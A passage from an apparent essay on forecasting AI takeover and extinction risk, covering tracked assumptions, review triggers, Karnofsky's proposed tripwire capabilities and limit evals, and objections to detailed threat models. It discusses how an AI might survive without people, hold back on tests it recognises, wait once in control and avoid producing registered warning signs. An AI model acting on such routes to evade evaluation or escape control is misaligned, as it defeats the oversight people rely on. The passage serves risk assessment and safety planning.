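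The method may work better on a single step than on the whole question. Some sceptics in the study thought a long tail of tasks would still need humans even after AI could do most cognitive work. This is the dispute in the worked example, and Cotra and Lee made some progress on it in one conversation. Cotra asked whether they could extrapolate from robot production once it was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is predictable after it starts, but said a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week still wouldn't be worth buying. The time a robot works between repairs is therefore a better crux for these two than the number of robots sold.

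### Tracking assumptions

Some of the conditions a scenario relies on will change before any registered deadline. Jackson and colleagues report that experts at their 2026 workshop wanted a system that records the assumptions behind each number in a risk model, the evidence for them and how confident the modellers are. Events such as a new kind of attack, a new test result or the failure of a core assumption would then trigger a review.

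One such assumption in the worked example is how long chips last. AI Impacts estimates that the graphics chips that run AI last about five to seven years. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. If an AI without people needed as long, its chips would fail before the factories restarted. But chips kept cool and clean might last for decades, and an AI could also collect spares from homes and data centres.

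| Assumption | Current figure | What triggers a review | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working life of AI chips | 5–7 years | Data centres report that most chips still work after 12 years | AI has much longer to learn chipmaking |
| Time to restart chip factories without their staff | Decades | An AI-run factory starts up within two years | The fourth obstacle in the register almost disappears |

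If chips last thirty years, an AI could survive for a long time with only enough robots to keep the power on, well before it could make new chips and multiply. The author would then have to split the step into "keeps running" and "keeps growing", and the first part would have a higher probability.

This is mostly bookkeeping, so it needs little proof that it works, but someone has to do it for years. Workshop participants worried that the field has too few people to keep up. Some of the best information, such as records of how attackers use AI models, belongs to AI companies, which may not share it. The easiest way to game the system is to write vague triggers, such as "a significantly more capable model", instead of specific ones, such as "data centres report 12 years". A vague trigger lets the author decide each time whether a review is due.

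### Tripwires

An indicator changes an estimate, but somebody still has to act on it. A tripwire is an AI capability that people agree in advance will require stronger safeguards. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, explains that most proposals had come from AI companies' own safety policies, with little explanation of how the companies chose them. He suggests that a tripwire should meet five conditions:

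- It is connected to a plausible threat model.
- The safeguards could be hard to put in place, so people need to prepare early.
- Without them, the damage could be very high, such as a real chance of more than $100 billion.
- The description is clear enough to guide a test.
- AI might gain the capability fairly soon.

He proposes six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, one concerns persuasion, and one concerns AI that can automate or greatly speed up AI research. None covers the worked example, because he considers only AI that works through a computer, as a remote employee would. He suggests that an AI's ability to do AI research could be an early sign that it can do research in other fields. But even Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research is at best weak evidence about robots, because someone has to build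 and test them in the physical world.

Karnofsky also wants each tripwire to have a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that is practical to run. For the worked example, AI-controlled robots could run a small power station and its repair shop for six months, while human staff watched and stepped in only to prevent an accident. If the robots succeeded, it would be prudent to assume that they might soon be able to run larger sites. Because such a test would be expensive, researchers would start with cheaper ones, such as replacing a broken pump. Robots that can't replace a pump would almost certainly fail the full test.

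A passed test is more informative than a failed one, since an AI can fail because the company testing it didn't try very hard. Karnofsky says testers need to find the best that an AI can do when people use it effectively. An AI that recognises the test might also hold back. A company can reword a tripwire as its models approach it, unless outsiders have to agree to the change. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. That is no reason to reject his criteria, but companies and their associates shouldn't be the only people setting the thresholds.

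### Three objections

The first objection is that detailed threat models help attackers. This is a serious concern for biological weapons, because attackers could use a list of obstacles to decide what to work on. It matters much less for the worked example, since everyone in the industry already knows that robots break down. Jackson and colleagues report support for tiered disclosure, which makes broad findings public but limits sensitive details to trusted technical bodies. Workshop participants also discussed legal protection for people who report a danger before anyone has fixed it.

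Secrecy makes gaming easier, though, because outsiders can't check whether an author has changed a forecast. One solution is to give a sealed copy of the forecast to an independent body on the day of registration. That body can later confirm what the author predicted and publish the results without the dangerous parts.

The second objection is that a long list of obstacles may falsely reassure people. All six obstacles in the register might only delay an AI, and the Existential Risk Observatory argued in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI already in control could wait. A commenter on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* expects an AI's fastest and cheapest route to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some people alive, possibly for generations. Lee likewise thinks AI could in theory run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade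 or more before robots could replace them, though he doubts that people would put up with it.

The register should therefore record whether each obstacle protects against extinction, a takeover or both. The 20% in the example is not the chance of a takeover by 2036. That chance could be higher, because a takeover may not need self-sufficient AI, or lower, because self-sufficient AI may never attempt one.

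The third objection is that a clever adversary will avoid every route on the list. It might, but an AI that avoids the easiest route has to use a slower or riskier one. The 5% for unlisted routes allows for this possibility. The author should raise that figure if new reviewers keep finding workable routes that aren't listed, and lower it if several independent teams search for a year and find none.

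An adversary could also read the registered signs and avoid producing them. An AI that knew about a test of its honesty could behave well until the test was over. It would have much more trouble hiding a million robots or a fully automated mine. If two signs have similar likelihood ratios, the author should register the one that would be harder to hide or fake.
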